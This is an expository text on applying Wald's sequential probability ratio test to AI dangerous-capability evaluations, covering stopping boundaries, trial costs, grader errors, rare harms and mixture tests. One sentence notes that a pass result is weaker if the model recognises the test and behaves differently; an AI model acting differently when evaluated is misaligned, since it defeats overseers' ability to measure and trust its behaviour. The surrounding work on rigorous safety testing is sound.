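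*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* gives the newest proof, which needs almost no technical machinery. It treats a coin that lands heads with probability slightly above or slightly below one half. It represents any stopping rule as a coloured grid, where each cell is a count of heads and tails and its colour means "declare heads-biased", "declare tails-biased" or "toss again". Wald's test is the colouring that stops along two parallel diagonal lines. The proof starts with an arbitrary colouring and replaces it with the two lines far from the origin. Few runs get that far, so this changes the total of errors and tosses by as little as one likes. The proof then extends the lines back towards the origin one row at a time and shows that no step raises the total. It covers only the symmetric coin, and it compares totals summed over the two hypotheses,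 whereas the 1948 theorem covers each hypothesis separately.

### How costs move the boundaries

Finding the exact boundaries for given costs usually takes a computer, but when errors are rare a short calculation comes close. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds. Raising A by 1% lowers the false-alarm probability, which is roughly 1/A, by 1% of itself. This saves F/A × 1%. It also makes a dangerous model take slightly longer to reach the boundary. If the log-likelihood ratio rises by I1 per trial on average under H1, the delay is 0.01/I1 trials. The saving and the delay balance when

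A = F × I1 / c

and the same reasoning at the other boundary, with I0 for the average fall per trial under H0, gives

1/B = M × I0 / c

The upper boundary depends on how bad a false alarm is, and the lower one on how bad a missed danger is. In the cyberattack example, I1 is 0.0413 and I0 is 0.0247. Setting A at 19.8 and B at 1/95 therefore amounts to treating a false alarm as being as bad as running about 480 more trials, and a missed danger as being as bad as running about 3,840 more, eight times as many.

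If trials cost $10 each, an evaluator using those boundaries has in effect valued a missed danger at less than $40,000, which is far too low for a model that might help with serious cyberattacks. If the evaluator instead values it at $100 million, or ten million trials, the lower boundary falls to about 1/247,000, and an unbroken run of clean replies has to last 302 trials instead of 111 to reach it. The cost of a missed danger is 2,600 times higher, but the clean run is less than three times as long because the running total is a logarithm. When trials are cheap and the harm is great, conventional error rates of 1% or 5% are too lax, and tightening them costs little.

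When missing a danger would do more harm, the evaluator takes longer to pass a system, but the upper boundary, which sets the standard for an alarm, stays the same.

When trials cost more, both boundaries move inwards. If the cost per trial doubles, A falls to 9.9 and B rises to 1/47.5. Two dangerous replies within the first 24 trials then trigger an alarm, where before they had to come within the first 7, and 94 clean replies are enough to pass. QuantEcon shows the same effect by simulating a different problem with very informative data. Each error there costs 25 and each draw 1.25. The optimal rule stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 3.85 or 0.34, takes 2.82 draws on average when the null hypothesis is true, and is right 80% of the time. When the cost per draw doubles, the rule takes fewer draws and is right less often.

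Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, solved exactly a symmetric case in which the two errors are equally bad. If observations favour the truth two times out of three, and an error is 100 times as bad as taking one observation, the best rule is to stop when one hypothesis leads by four observations. By his formula, the required lead rises to eight if an error is 1,000 times as bad, and to eleven if it is 10,000 times as bad. If an error is no more than thirteen times as bad, nobody should take more than one observation, however reliable the evidence is.

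The prior shifts both boundaries by the same amount on the logarithmic scale. An evaluator in the cyberattack example who begins with odds of danger of 1 to 9 should multiply both boundaries by 9. An alarm then requires four dangerous replies within 34 trials, and 58 clean replies in a row pass the model. The Bayesian version therefore calls for care when one party wants a pass, because a developer who thinks the model is probably safe will reach one in about half the trials a neutral evaluator would need. Fixing alpha and beta instead prevents the developer's optimism from affecting the result.

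In the Bayesian version, the best verdict given the data doesn't depend on why testing stopped, as Parmigiani (2012) explains in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. The stopping rule contributes the same factor to the probability of the data under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. The rule still affects how often the whole procedure errs.

### The average number of trials

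Wald found the expected sample size with an identity that now has his name. For independent trials with one distribution, and a test whose expected length is finite:

average total when the test stops = average number of trials × average change per trial

The average total equals the average number of trials times the average change per trial. This identity needs a proof because the number of trials depends on the outcomes, and the MIT notes give one. Trial 50 changes the total only if the test gets that far, which depends only on the first 49 outcomes. The outcome of trial 50 is independent of those, so its average contribution is the probability of reaching trial 50 times the average change per trial. Adding up the contributions of all trials gives the identity, because the probabilities of reaching trial 1, trial 2 and so on sum to the average number of trials.

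In the cyberattack example a dangerous reply adds 1.609 to the total and a clean one subtracts 0.0412. The average change per trial is

under H0: 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247

under H1: 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413

If the total always landed exactly on a boundary, the test would end at 2.99 or −4.55. With error rates of 5% and 1%, the average final total would be 0.05 × 2.99 − 0.95 × 4.55, or −4.18, under H0, and 0.99 × 2.99 − 0.01 × 4.55, or 2.91, under H1. Dividing each by the average change per trial under the same hypothesis gives about 169 trials for a model at the acceptable rate and about 70 for one at the dangerous rate.

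These figures ignore overshoot, which matters substantially for alarms. When the test raises an alarm on a dangerous model, the total averages about 3.62, while the boundary is 2.99. Computing the exact probability of each count after every trial gives averages of 176 trials under H0 and 86 under H1.

The smallest fixed-size test with a false-alarm probability of at most 5% and a miss probability of at most 1% takes 259 trials, and a model fails it by giving six or more dangerous replies. Wald's test needs on average about a third fewer trials on an acceptable model and two thirds fewer on a dangerous one. These figures understate the difference because the fixed-size test has a false-alarm probability of 4.7%, compared with 2.9% for Wald's test. A fixed-size test with error probabilities as small as Wald's test actually achieves would take 288 trials.

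When the two rates are closer together, every test takes longer, but Wald's test keeps its advantage. If the dangerous rate were 2% instead of 5%, with everything else the same, Wald's formula would give about 1,340 trials under H0 and 740 under H1, while a fixed-size test would need roughly 2,400. Stricter error limits add far fewer trials. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that the number of trials a test with only an upper boundary b needs to detect a true H1 is about ln b divided by the average change per trial, with a correction that grows as the square root of ln b. Raising the boundary from 20 to 400 therefore roughly doubles the number of trials while cutting the limit on false alarms by a factor of twenty.

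### Long runs and harm rates in between

The test averages 176 trials, but its length varies widely. On a model at the acceptable rate, about 14% of runs last longer than the 259 trials of the fixed-size test, 5% last longer than 311, and about 1% last longer than 430. An evaluator who has booked graders for a week might reasonably prefer the fixed-size test because its length is known in advance.

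The theorem is also silent about harm rates other than p0 and p1, where the test can be much slower:

| True harm rate | Average trials | Runs longer than 259 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 111 | none |
| 1% | 176 | 14% |
| 2.5% | 245 | 36% |
| 5% | 86 | 4% |

When 2.5% of replies are dangerous, the evidence from dangerous and clean replies cancels out on average, and one run in twenty takes more than 630 trials. The average is still slightly below the fixed-size test's 259 trials, but with stricter error limits the sequential test can need more trials on average than the fixed-size test.

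Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked in the 1950s which test minimises the expected sample size at the harm rate where that size is largest, given limits on the two error rates. This is called the Kiefer–Weiss problem, and the bibliography of Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* lists papers on it by Weiss in 1962, Gary Lorden in 1976 and Bennett Eisenberg in 1982. Lorden worked on a modified version, which minimises the expected sample size at one chosen harm rate between the two being tested.

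Lorden's test adds that middle rate as a third hypothesis, say 2.5% in the cyberattack example. The evaluator declares danger once the data are 20 times as probable at 2.5% as at 1%, and declares the system acceptable once they are 100 times as probable at 2.5% as at 5%. By the same argument that gives Wald's bounds, the probability of a false alarm is then at most 1/20 and that of a missed danger at most 1/100. The two boundaries converge, so every run ends by trial 455. But clear cases take longer than under Wald's test. A model that gives no dangerous replies needs 178 trials to pass instead of 111. Which test is better depends on whether the evaluator expects mostly clear cases or mostly borderline ones.

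Wald advised choosing p1 as the smallest departure from p0 that has practical importance, so that either verdict is tolerable for harm rates in between (Shim, 2025, *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*). That is hard to accept in the cyberattack example, where his test passes a model with a harm rate of 2.5%, two and a half times the acceptable rate, a little over 40% of the time. An evaluator who finds this pass rate intolerable has set p1 too high.

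Shim also points out that early stopping exaggerates the size of an effect. If a test raises an alarm at trial 6 after two dangerous replies, the observed rate is 33%, though the model's harm rate may well be 5%. The alarm is good evidence that the harm rate is nearer 5% than 1%, but the fraction of dangerous replies at that point is a poor estimate of it.

### Capping the number of trials

In practice every evaluation has a budget, and some runs will reach it without a verdict. How the evaluator treats those runs changes the error probabilities. Suppose the cyberattack test must end at trial 191. By then 24% of runs on a model at the acceptable rate and 9% of runs on a model at the dangerous rate are still undecided, each with three to six dangerous replies.

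| Undecided runs at trial 191 | False alarm | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| no cap, testing continues | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| all count as acceptable | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| danger if likelihood ratio is above 1 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| danger if likelihood ratio is above 1/8 | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| all count as dangerous | 26.9% | 0.8% |

The second row shows the main risk for a safety evaluation. If running out of money counts as a pass, a tight budget makes a missed danger almost ten times as likely. The cutoff of 1/8 comes from Polson and colleagues' rule for a decision that can't wait, which is to declare danger when the likelihood ratio reaches the prior odds of acceptability times F/M, the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed danger. At even odds, with a missed danger eight times as bad as a false alarm, that product is 1/8.

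A generous cap on the number of trials gives the evaluator a firm maximum and preserves both error guarantees. With a limit of 391 trials, under 2% of runs on an acceptable model are undecided at the end. Counting them all as dangerous keeps the false-alarm probability below the 5% target, because overshoot had already made it lower than 5%. It also cannot raise the probability of missing a dangerous model. But it does produce more alarms for models with intermediate rates. At a rate of 2.5%, about one in six runs reaches the limit and is counted as dangerous.

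When the number of trials is tightly capped, a fixed-size test can be better. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with normally distributed measurements, a null hypothesis of mean 0, an alternative of mean 0.3, a cap of 100 observations, and a 5% limit on false alarms. An ordinary fixed-size test detects the alternative 91% of the time, while a sequential test that stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 detects it within the 100 observations only 79% of the time.

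That comparison favours the sequential test, because only the sequential test uses the true mean of 0.3. If it has to estimate the mean as it goes, its power drops to 47%. Drawing a random number at the end to use up the rest of the error allowance raises the 79% to 84%, which still leaves a gap.

This is consistent with Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, which concerns the average number of trials when testing may go on as long as necessary. Koning and van Meer ask what a test has found by a set deadline. By the Neyman–Pearson result, no test can have more power at a deadline than the fixed-size test designed for that deadline. The gap is smaller in the cyberattack example, where Wald's test has raised the alarm on about 95% of models at the dangerous rate by trial 259, against 99% for the fixed test.

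Koning and van Meer's remedy is to keep the fixed-size test and monitor it as the data arrive. After each observation, the tester computes the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, that the fixed test will end in a rejection given the data so far. This probability starts at the test's false-alarm probability. At the last observation it is 1 if the fixed test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so no power is lost. Its average under the null hypothesis never changes, so the tester can safely look at it after every observation.

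In the cyberattack example, the number starts at 4.7%. If three of the first 100 replies are dangerous, it rises to 21%, the probability that a model with a 1% harm rate gives at least three more dangerous replies in the remaining 159 trials. An evaluator who has to stop there can use 21% as the significance level of a later test on fresh trials, and the two stages together will still raise a false alarm at most 4.7% of the time. This is useful when one team begins an evaluation and another finishes it.

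The method gives less help to an evaluator who wants to finish early. In a typical run with the normal data, the number is above 99.9% from about the 78th observation, but it can't reach 100% until the hundredth, because an extreme final measurement could in principle reverse the verdict. Stopping once the number passes some threshold γ raises the limit on the false alarm rate from alpha to alpha/γ, a result from 1982 work on clinical trials.

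With yes-or-no outcomes, the result of the fixed 259-trial test can be certain before the last trial. The sixth dangerous reply settles it, which takes about 120 trials on average for a model at the dangerous rate. For an acceptable model, the result is certain only when too few trials remain to reach six dangerous replies, which never happens before trial 254. Wald's test averages 86 trials on the dangerous model and 176 on the acceptable one. An evaluator with a hard limit near 259 trials can keep the fixed test's extra power and stop once its result is certain, while one who can let a few runs go on much longer will use fewer trials on average with Wald's test.

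## Testing one fixed model for a dangerous capability

Wald's test assumes that every trial has the same probability of a dangerous outcome. A model with fixed weights can meet that condition if the evaluator also fixes everything else that affects the outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* lists four such things: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method.

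### What counts as a trial

Suppose each reply in the cyberattack example has a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is the acceptable rate. If the evaluator sends each prompt five times and counts the prompt as dangerous when any reply is, the rate per prompt is 4.9%, assuming independent replies, which is almost exactly the dangerous rate. The values of p0 and p1 are therefore meaningful only once the evaluator has specified whether a trial is a reply or a prompt.

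*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 doesn't give enough information to calculate the harm rate per reply, which matters because users receive replies. Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the harm rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Treating all 1,640 replies as separate observations in Wald's test would not have been valid either, because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

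What counts as one trial depends on the threat. For an attacker who can retry freely, a trial should be a prompt with many attempts. For a long task such as breaking into a network, it is one attempt with a stated computation budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Optimal stopping* that restricted budgets can systematically underestimate what newer models can do. When a human expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, the whole exchange is one trial.

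Evaluators also have to choose between many prompts and many replies per prompt. One reply to each of many prompts measures the average harm rate across prompts, while many replies to one prompt measure the rate for that prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that safety evaluations often sample a single output per prompt. Others sample hundreds per prompt, but according to the paper that is probably still too few to show how prone a model is to misbehave.

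### How scoring changes the harm rate

The test uses only the grader's marks, so when dangerous replies are rare, even a small error rate on harmless replies has a large effect. Suppose the grader catches every dangerous reply but also flags one harmless reply in a hundred. A model with a harm rate of 1% then has 1.99% of its replies flagged, and the cyberattack test raises a false alarm about 30% of the time instead of 2.9%.

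The evaluator can correct for this by restating both hypotheses as rates of flagged replies, 1.99% and 5.95%. A flagged reply then multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 3 instead of 5. By Wald's formula, the expected number of trials rises from 169 to 224 for an acceptable model and from 70 to 110 for a dangerous one. This correction requires an estimate of the grader's error rate, so some replies need a second, more careful reading.

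Missing dangerous replies is worse for safety than flagging harmless ones. If a model's harm rate is 5% and the grader misses half of the dangerous replies, the grader flags only 2.5% of replies, and the test passes the model more than 40% of the time instead of 1%.

### What each verdict supports

A single dangerous reply proves that the model can produce one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes successes in testing as a lower bound on capability, meaning that the system can do at least this much. An alarm in Wald's test is evidence about how often the model produces such replies. The results are then at least 19.8 times as probable at a harm rate of 5% as at 1%, and the test rarely raises an alarm for an acceptable model.

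For some capabilities, such as designing a working weapon, one success may be enough to decide that the model is dangerous. The evaluator can then set p0 to zero, so that any dangerous reply makes the likelihood ratio infinite and ends the test. With p1 at 5% and a 1% limit on the chance of passing a dangerous model, the model passes after 90 trials without a dangerous reply. Because a single grading mistake can also end the test, someone has to reproduce and check the dangerous reply before acting on it.

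A model with a harm rate of 5% or more would reach the lower boundary only about 1% of the time, under this procedure and with this grader. Reaching it therefore supports a narrower claim than "the model is safe", and that claim is weaker still if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

The claim also covers only the kind of prompts the evaluator sampled. A clean result on one distribution of prompts does not limit the harm rate on another, because all the harm could lie in prompts the test almost never draws. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This does not show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, since ordinary users mostly do not attack. In *Certifying Capabilities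 from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can guarantee performance on a whole family of tasks. They find that, with several test environments, the number of trials needed depends on how much the environments differ.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

Regulators and developers' own safety commitments increasingly call for testing before release, and release usually depends on a finding that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that current practice easily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely rigorous evidence that it cannot.

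Their null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, so their notation is the reverse of the one used here. Their threshold p0 is the dangerous success rate, written p1 here. The evaluator assumes that the model succeeds at least that often and looks for enough evidence to reject the assumption. Wrongly rejecting it means missing a danger. The power of the test is the probability of correctly concluding that the capability is absent.

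In the fixed-size version of the test, the evaluator runs n trials, counts k dangerous outcomes, and computes the probability that a model with a harm rate of p1 would give k or fewer. If that probability is at most beta, the evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below p1. With p1 at 5% and beta at 1%, 90 trials with no dangerous outcomes are enough, but a model with an acceptable harm rate of 1% would fail this test 60% of the time. Allowing up to five dangerous outcomes in 259 trials reduces that failure rate to 4.7%.

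Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version from Wald's test. For a model that lacks the capability, it cuts the average number of trials by as much as 40% without loosening the error limits. In the cyberattack example, Wald's test averages 176 trials on an acceptable model, 39% fewer than the 288 needed by a fixed-size test with the same actual error rates.

A model with no failures does not pass sooner under the sequential test. In the cyberattack example it needs 111 trials, compared with 90 under the plan that allows no failures. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reach the same conclusion about test drives for automatic braking systems. In the version of Wald's test they analyse, with a 1% limit on passing an unacceptable system, the minimum distance is shorter than the failure-free plan's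 only if the test is allowed to fail good systems more than about 92% of the time. They see the main benefit as being able to continue the test after a failure, which would force a restart under the failure-free plan.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests that were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, a developer might claim a harm rate below 1% after 100 clean trials, but a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would also produce 100 clean trials 37% of the time. No outcome of a 100-trial test could therefore support the claim at the usual 5% level, and the evaluator could have calculated this before running the test.

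Evaluators usually test for several capabilities at once, which gives more chances for error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error limit by the number of capabilities, m. The Simes procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with beta/m, the second with 2 × beta/m, and so on. It can detect several moderately small p-values that Bonferroni would miss. But on its own it shows only that at least one capability is absent, and identifying which one takes further steps.

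The Bonferroni correction adds relatively few trials at the lower boundary of the sequential test. With ten capabilities, it lowers the allowed probability of missing each danger from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the number of consecutive clean trials needed to reach that boundary from 111 to 167.

Whether to correct for running ten tests depends on the decision. If the model may be released only after passing all ten, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for missed dangers, because a model with one dangerous capability passes only if the test for that capability misses it, which happens at most about 1% of the time. The evaluator does need the correction when publishing ten separate findings of absence with a 99% chance that none of them is wrong.

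False alarms accumulate under the release rule. If the ten tests are independent and each has an actual false-alarm rate of 2.9%, a wholly acceptable model sets off at least one alarm about a quarter of the time. Correcting for this requires raising the upper boundary to about 200, so that an alarm takes at least four dangerous replies instead of two. If an alarm leads only to a closer look, the uncorrected boundary is the better choice.

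### Choosing the dangerous rate

The number of trials depends far more on the gap between p0 and p1 than on the error limits. In the table, p0 stays at 1% and the error limits stay at 5% and 1%, while p1 moves closer to p0. The averages come from Wald's formula, which ignores overshoot.

| Dangerous rate p1 | Clean run needed to pass | Average trials at 1% | Average trials at p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
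| 5% | 111 | 169 | 70 |
| 3% | 224 | 453 | 221 |
| 2% | 449 | 1,339 | 744 |
| 1.5% | 900 | 4,360 | 2,659 |

Halving a small gap between p0 and p1 roughly quadruples the average number of trials, which grows without limit as p1 approaches p0. An evaluator with a fixed budget is therefore tempted to choose p1 to fit that budget.

One published proposal for driver-assistance systems takes the acceptable distance between failures from observed data, then uses a confidence interval to derive the shorter distance that counts as dangerous. Betschinske and colleagues call this derivation arbitrary. The criticism is fair, because a confidence interval describes how uncertain an estimate is and has no bearing on how often a car should be allowed to brake for no reason.

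Evaluators can't avoid having a range of harm rates with no guarantee by using a test that specifies only one rate. For example, suppose a model passes after 59 clean trials, which rejects a harm rate of 5% at the 5% level. Under this plan, a model has a 95% chance of passing only if its harm rate is below about 0.09%. Between 0.09% and 5%, the verdict depends largely on luck. Wald's test requires the evaluator to declare this range, usually called the indifference zone, before starting.

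Declaring a zone also prevents close cases from using up the whole budget. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, compared about a thousand pairs of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To establish which model was better, they typically needed the full benchmark for pairs less than 1.2 points apart. Such pairs needed substantially fewer examples when the test could stop once it had shown that the difference was under 2 points.

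The zone between p0 and p1 can lie on either side of a policy limit. If a policy caps the harm rate at 1%, and the test sets p0 at 1% and p1 at 5%, a model with a harm rate of 2.5% breaks the policy but still passes more than 40% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the driver-assistance proposal has this flaw, and recommend placing both rates on the safe side of the limit. Here that would put p1 at 1% and p0 at, for example, 0.2%. Every model that breaks the policy would then have at most about a 1% chance of passing. But a model that caused no harm during the test would need 566 trials to pass instead of 111, and a model with a harm rate of 0.2% would need about 870 trials on average. A developer could shorten the test by making the model much safer than the policy requires.

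### Rare harms

Some harms are so serious that even one harmful reply in a thousand is too many. With rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, Section 1's example of 520 clean prompts gave a likelihood ratio of only 0.77. On the logarithmic scale, the total has moved 0.26 of the 4.55 needed to reach the lower boundary.

With the error limits of the cyberattack example, reaching that boundary takes about 9,100 clean trials in a row. A model with a true harm rate of 0.05% will usually give some dangerous replies along the way, and each one cancels the evidence from 1,385 clean ones, so the test takes about 27,000 trials on average. A model at 0.1% takes about 15,000 on average, and a fixed-size test would take roughly 49,000. At $10 a trial, passing the 0.05% model on one capability with the sequential test would cost about $270,000 on average.

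The test is also slow to detect a serious danger when both rates are this low. Each dangerous reply only doubles the likelihood ratio, so four dangerous replies in the first four trials would not trigger an alarm. That result would be extremely improbable at either rate, and any sensible evaluator would stop, but Wald's test continues because it compares only 0.05% with 0.1%. Tests that estimate the rate of dangerous replies from the data avoid this problem.

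How much a clean sheet is worth, compared with one observed harm, depends on the rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* works out where the two carry equal weight. When harms are rare, n clean trials lower the log-likelihood ratio by about n × (p1 − p0), and one dangerous reply raises it by ln(p1/p0). The two results are equally strong, in opposite directions, when

n × (p1 − p0) = ½ × ln(p1/p0)

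For 520 prompts, with the acceptable rate p0 at half the dangerous rate p1, finding no harmful outputs and finding exactly one are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when p1 is 0.133%. When p1 is higher, finding none is the stronger evidence. If p0 is 0.5% and p1 is 1%, finding none favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 14. Finding one also favours it, by a factor of 7, because about five would be expected at the dangerous rate. When p1 is below 0.133%, finding one is the stronger evidence. If p0 is 0.005% and p1 is 0.01%, it nearly doubles the odds of danger, while finding none lowers them by less than 3%.

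The crossing point falls only in inverse proportion to the size of the benchmark. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014% and the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate. Stopping early does not help either, because the likelihood ratio after a given number of clean trials is the same in a sequential test as in a fixed-size test.

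The eight existing benchmarks that the paper examines are far smaller, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses on 520 prompts, and it takes almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight benchmarks have at least that many. A benchmark result with no harmful responses can therefore be good evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones.

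### Separating the hypotheses better

An evaluator can also make each trial more informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that the value of a testing procedure depends on how much its results differ between dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose a skilled red-teaming campaign elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If a fixed set of prompts elicits harm in 0.1% of replies from dangerous models and 0.05% from acceptable ones, the evaluator would need about 4,400 clean replies to reduce the odds by the same factor.

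In Wald's test, each successful campaign multiplies the likelihood ratio by 9 and each failure divides it by 9. With the boundaries of the cyberattack example, the test raises an alarm when there are two more successes than failures and passes the model when there are three more failures than successes. It takes about 2.5 campaigns on average for a dangerous model and 3.7 for an acceptable one.

A high success rate on dangerous models is not enough to make a failure strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the campaign works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than a single failure of the first procedure. Published attack success rates usually give only one of these two numbers.

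These success rates are hard to measure. Measuring the rate for dangerous models requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Laboratories often build such models but seldom report how often their procedures succeed on them. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable, though an upper limit is enough for a cautious calculation. The campaigns in the example are hypothetical. If the true rate on dangerous models were 50% instead of 90%, three failures in a row would be far weaker evidence that a model is acceptable, because a dangerous model would produce them one time in eight.

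### Stopping for precision instead of a decision

Wald's test stops when the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough. Most of the recent tools for shortening AI evaluations instead use a precision-based rule, which stops when the estimate of the model's success rate is accurate enough, whatever that rate is.

The two rules can require very different numbers of trials. If a model gives dangerous replies half the time, Wald's test in the cyberattack example raises an alarm after about four trials on average, while estimating the rate to within 2.5 percentage points either way, at 97% confidence, takes about 1,900 independent trials. Nearly all of those 1,900 trials would be unnecessary for deciding whether to release the model, but four trials would be far too few to forecast how many harmful replies a million users will receive.

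AISI's open-source tool optstop uses the precision rule. It tracks a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability according to a Bayesian model, and by default stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance, each with about 2,000 planned trials. The evaluations ran to the end while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

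Those savings don't carry over directly to tests for rare dangers. An interval from 0% to 4.9% is precise enough for optstop's default setting, but it covers nearly the whole range between the acceptable and dangerous rates in the cyberattack example. Pilditch recognises the risk of stopping before a rare success appears, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The interval then has to be less than 1 percentage point wide.

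In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, a version without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. The released default is 1%, so at that setting the safeguard might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%. The tool's model for yes-or-no scores also keeps each item's success rate at or above 0.25%, so it cannot represent the rates of 0.05% and 0.1% in the rare-harm example.

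A narrow interval also guarantees less than a limit on errors. In another of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

Arviv and colleagues offer both kinds of rule in one framework. They divide an evaluation into batches and check the results after each one, using a method that Stuart Pocock published for clinical trials in 1977. The method applies the same stricter threshold at every check, and it assumes independent observations and a number of checks fixed in advance. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the computation.

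One of their rules stops testing as soon as a model's score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold. In a simulated search for good models, they used it to discard those scoring below 60 points, and estimated the rest to within 2 points either way. This took 30% of the full benchmark, compared with 50% when they estimated every model to the same precision. An evaluator screening for dangerous capabilities could likewise use this rule to clear or flag each model, then use the remaining trials to estimate the harm rates of the flagged models.

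## When the dangerous rate is unknown or the tests are chosen as one goes

Wald's test requires the evaluator to choose a dangerous rate p1 before the first trial. Evaluators rarely know how often a dangerous version of a new model would do harm. A wrong guess doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but it can make the test slow or unable to detect the danger.

### What a wrong guess costs

A test of 1% against 5% keeps its error limits when the hypotheses are "at most 1%" and "at least 5%", because a higher harm rate never makes an alarm less likely. For false alarms there is a second way to see this. For a model with harm rate p, each trial in the cyberattack example multiplies the likelihood ratio on average by

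5 × p + (0.95/0.99) × (1 − p)

which is exactly 1 when p is 1% and below 1 at every lower rate.

The number of trials has no such guarantee. Suppose the evaluator tests 1% against 5% and uses only an upper boundary, at 20. A model with a harm rate of 20% sets off the alarm after about 13 trials on average, compared with about 10 for a test of 1% against 20%. At a harm rate of 3%, Wald's formula gives about 360 trials, compared with 230 for a test of 1% against 3%. At 2%, the log-likelihood ratio falls on average, and fewer than half of such models ever set off the alarm, though all of them eventually would in a test of 1% against 2%.

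Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations*, give an exact formula for an idealised case, a continuous signal with normally distributed noise. If the true mean is μ and the test assumes a mean of m, the average time to reject a mean of zero is

ln(1/alpha) / (m × (μ − m/2))

The test is fastest when the assumed mean m equals the true mean μ. Assuming half or one and a half times the true mean makes it a third slower. If the assumed mean is at least twice the true mean, the test may never reject. Overestimating the danger is the worse mistake, because a test designed for a very dangerous model can overlook a moderately dangerous one.

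### Averaging over many dangerous rates

An evaluator who doesn't know the dangerous rate can compute the likelihood ratio for several possible dangerous rates and take a weighted average. Shim traces this mixture test to a 1970 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins. The weights must add up to 1, and the evaluator must choose them before the first trial. They can also be spread over a continuous range of rates, which makes the average an integral.

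In the cyberattack example, suppose the evaluator gives a weight of one third each to 2%, 5% and 20%. If the first reply is dangerous, the three likelihood ratios are 2, 5 and 20, and their weighted average is 9. A second dangerous reply then raises the alarm if it comes by trial 12, compared with trial 7 in the test of 1% against 5%. A third has to come by trial 32 instead of 47. Against a model with a 20% harm rate, the mixture needs about 11.5 trials on average, compared with 13 for the test of 1% against 5% and 10 for the test of 1% against 20%.

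The mixture is always at least a third of each of its three ratios, so it reaches 20 by the time any one of them reaches 60. For a model with a 5% harm rate, this adds at most about 27 trials on average. With ten equally weighted rates instead of three, the limit would be about 56, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rates.

The mixture also fixes a problem that Wald's test has with rare harms. When the test compares an acceptable rate of 0.05% with a dangerous rate of 0.1%, it continues even if the first four replies are all dangerous. If the evaluator instead puts half the weight on 0.1% and half on 10%, a single dangerous reply within the first 16 trials raises an alarm. A model at the acceptable rate would produce one that early less than 1% of the time.

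A mixture is a Bayes factor whose weights are a prior distribution over dangerous rates. If every rate in the mixture is above p0, the average multiplier of each ratio is at most 1 for an acceptable model, so the false-alarm limit holds even if the prior is badly wrong. A poor choice of weights only makes the test slower.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

The other repair is to learn the dangerous rate during the test, which is easiest to understand as a gambling game. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) traces the idea to J. L. Kelly, who showed in 1956 how fast a gambler with favourable odds can grow a fortune, and to 1974 papers by Thomas Cover and by Robbins and David Siegmund.

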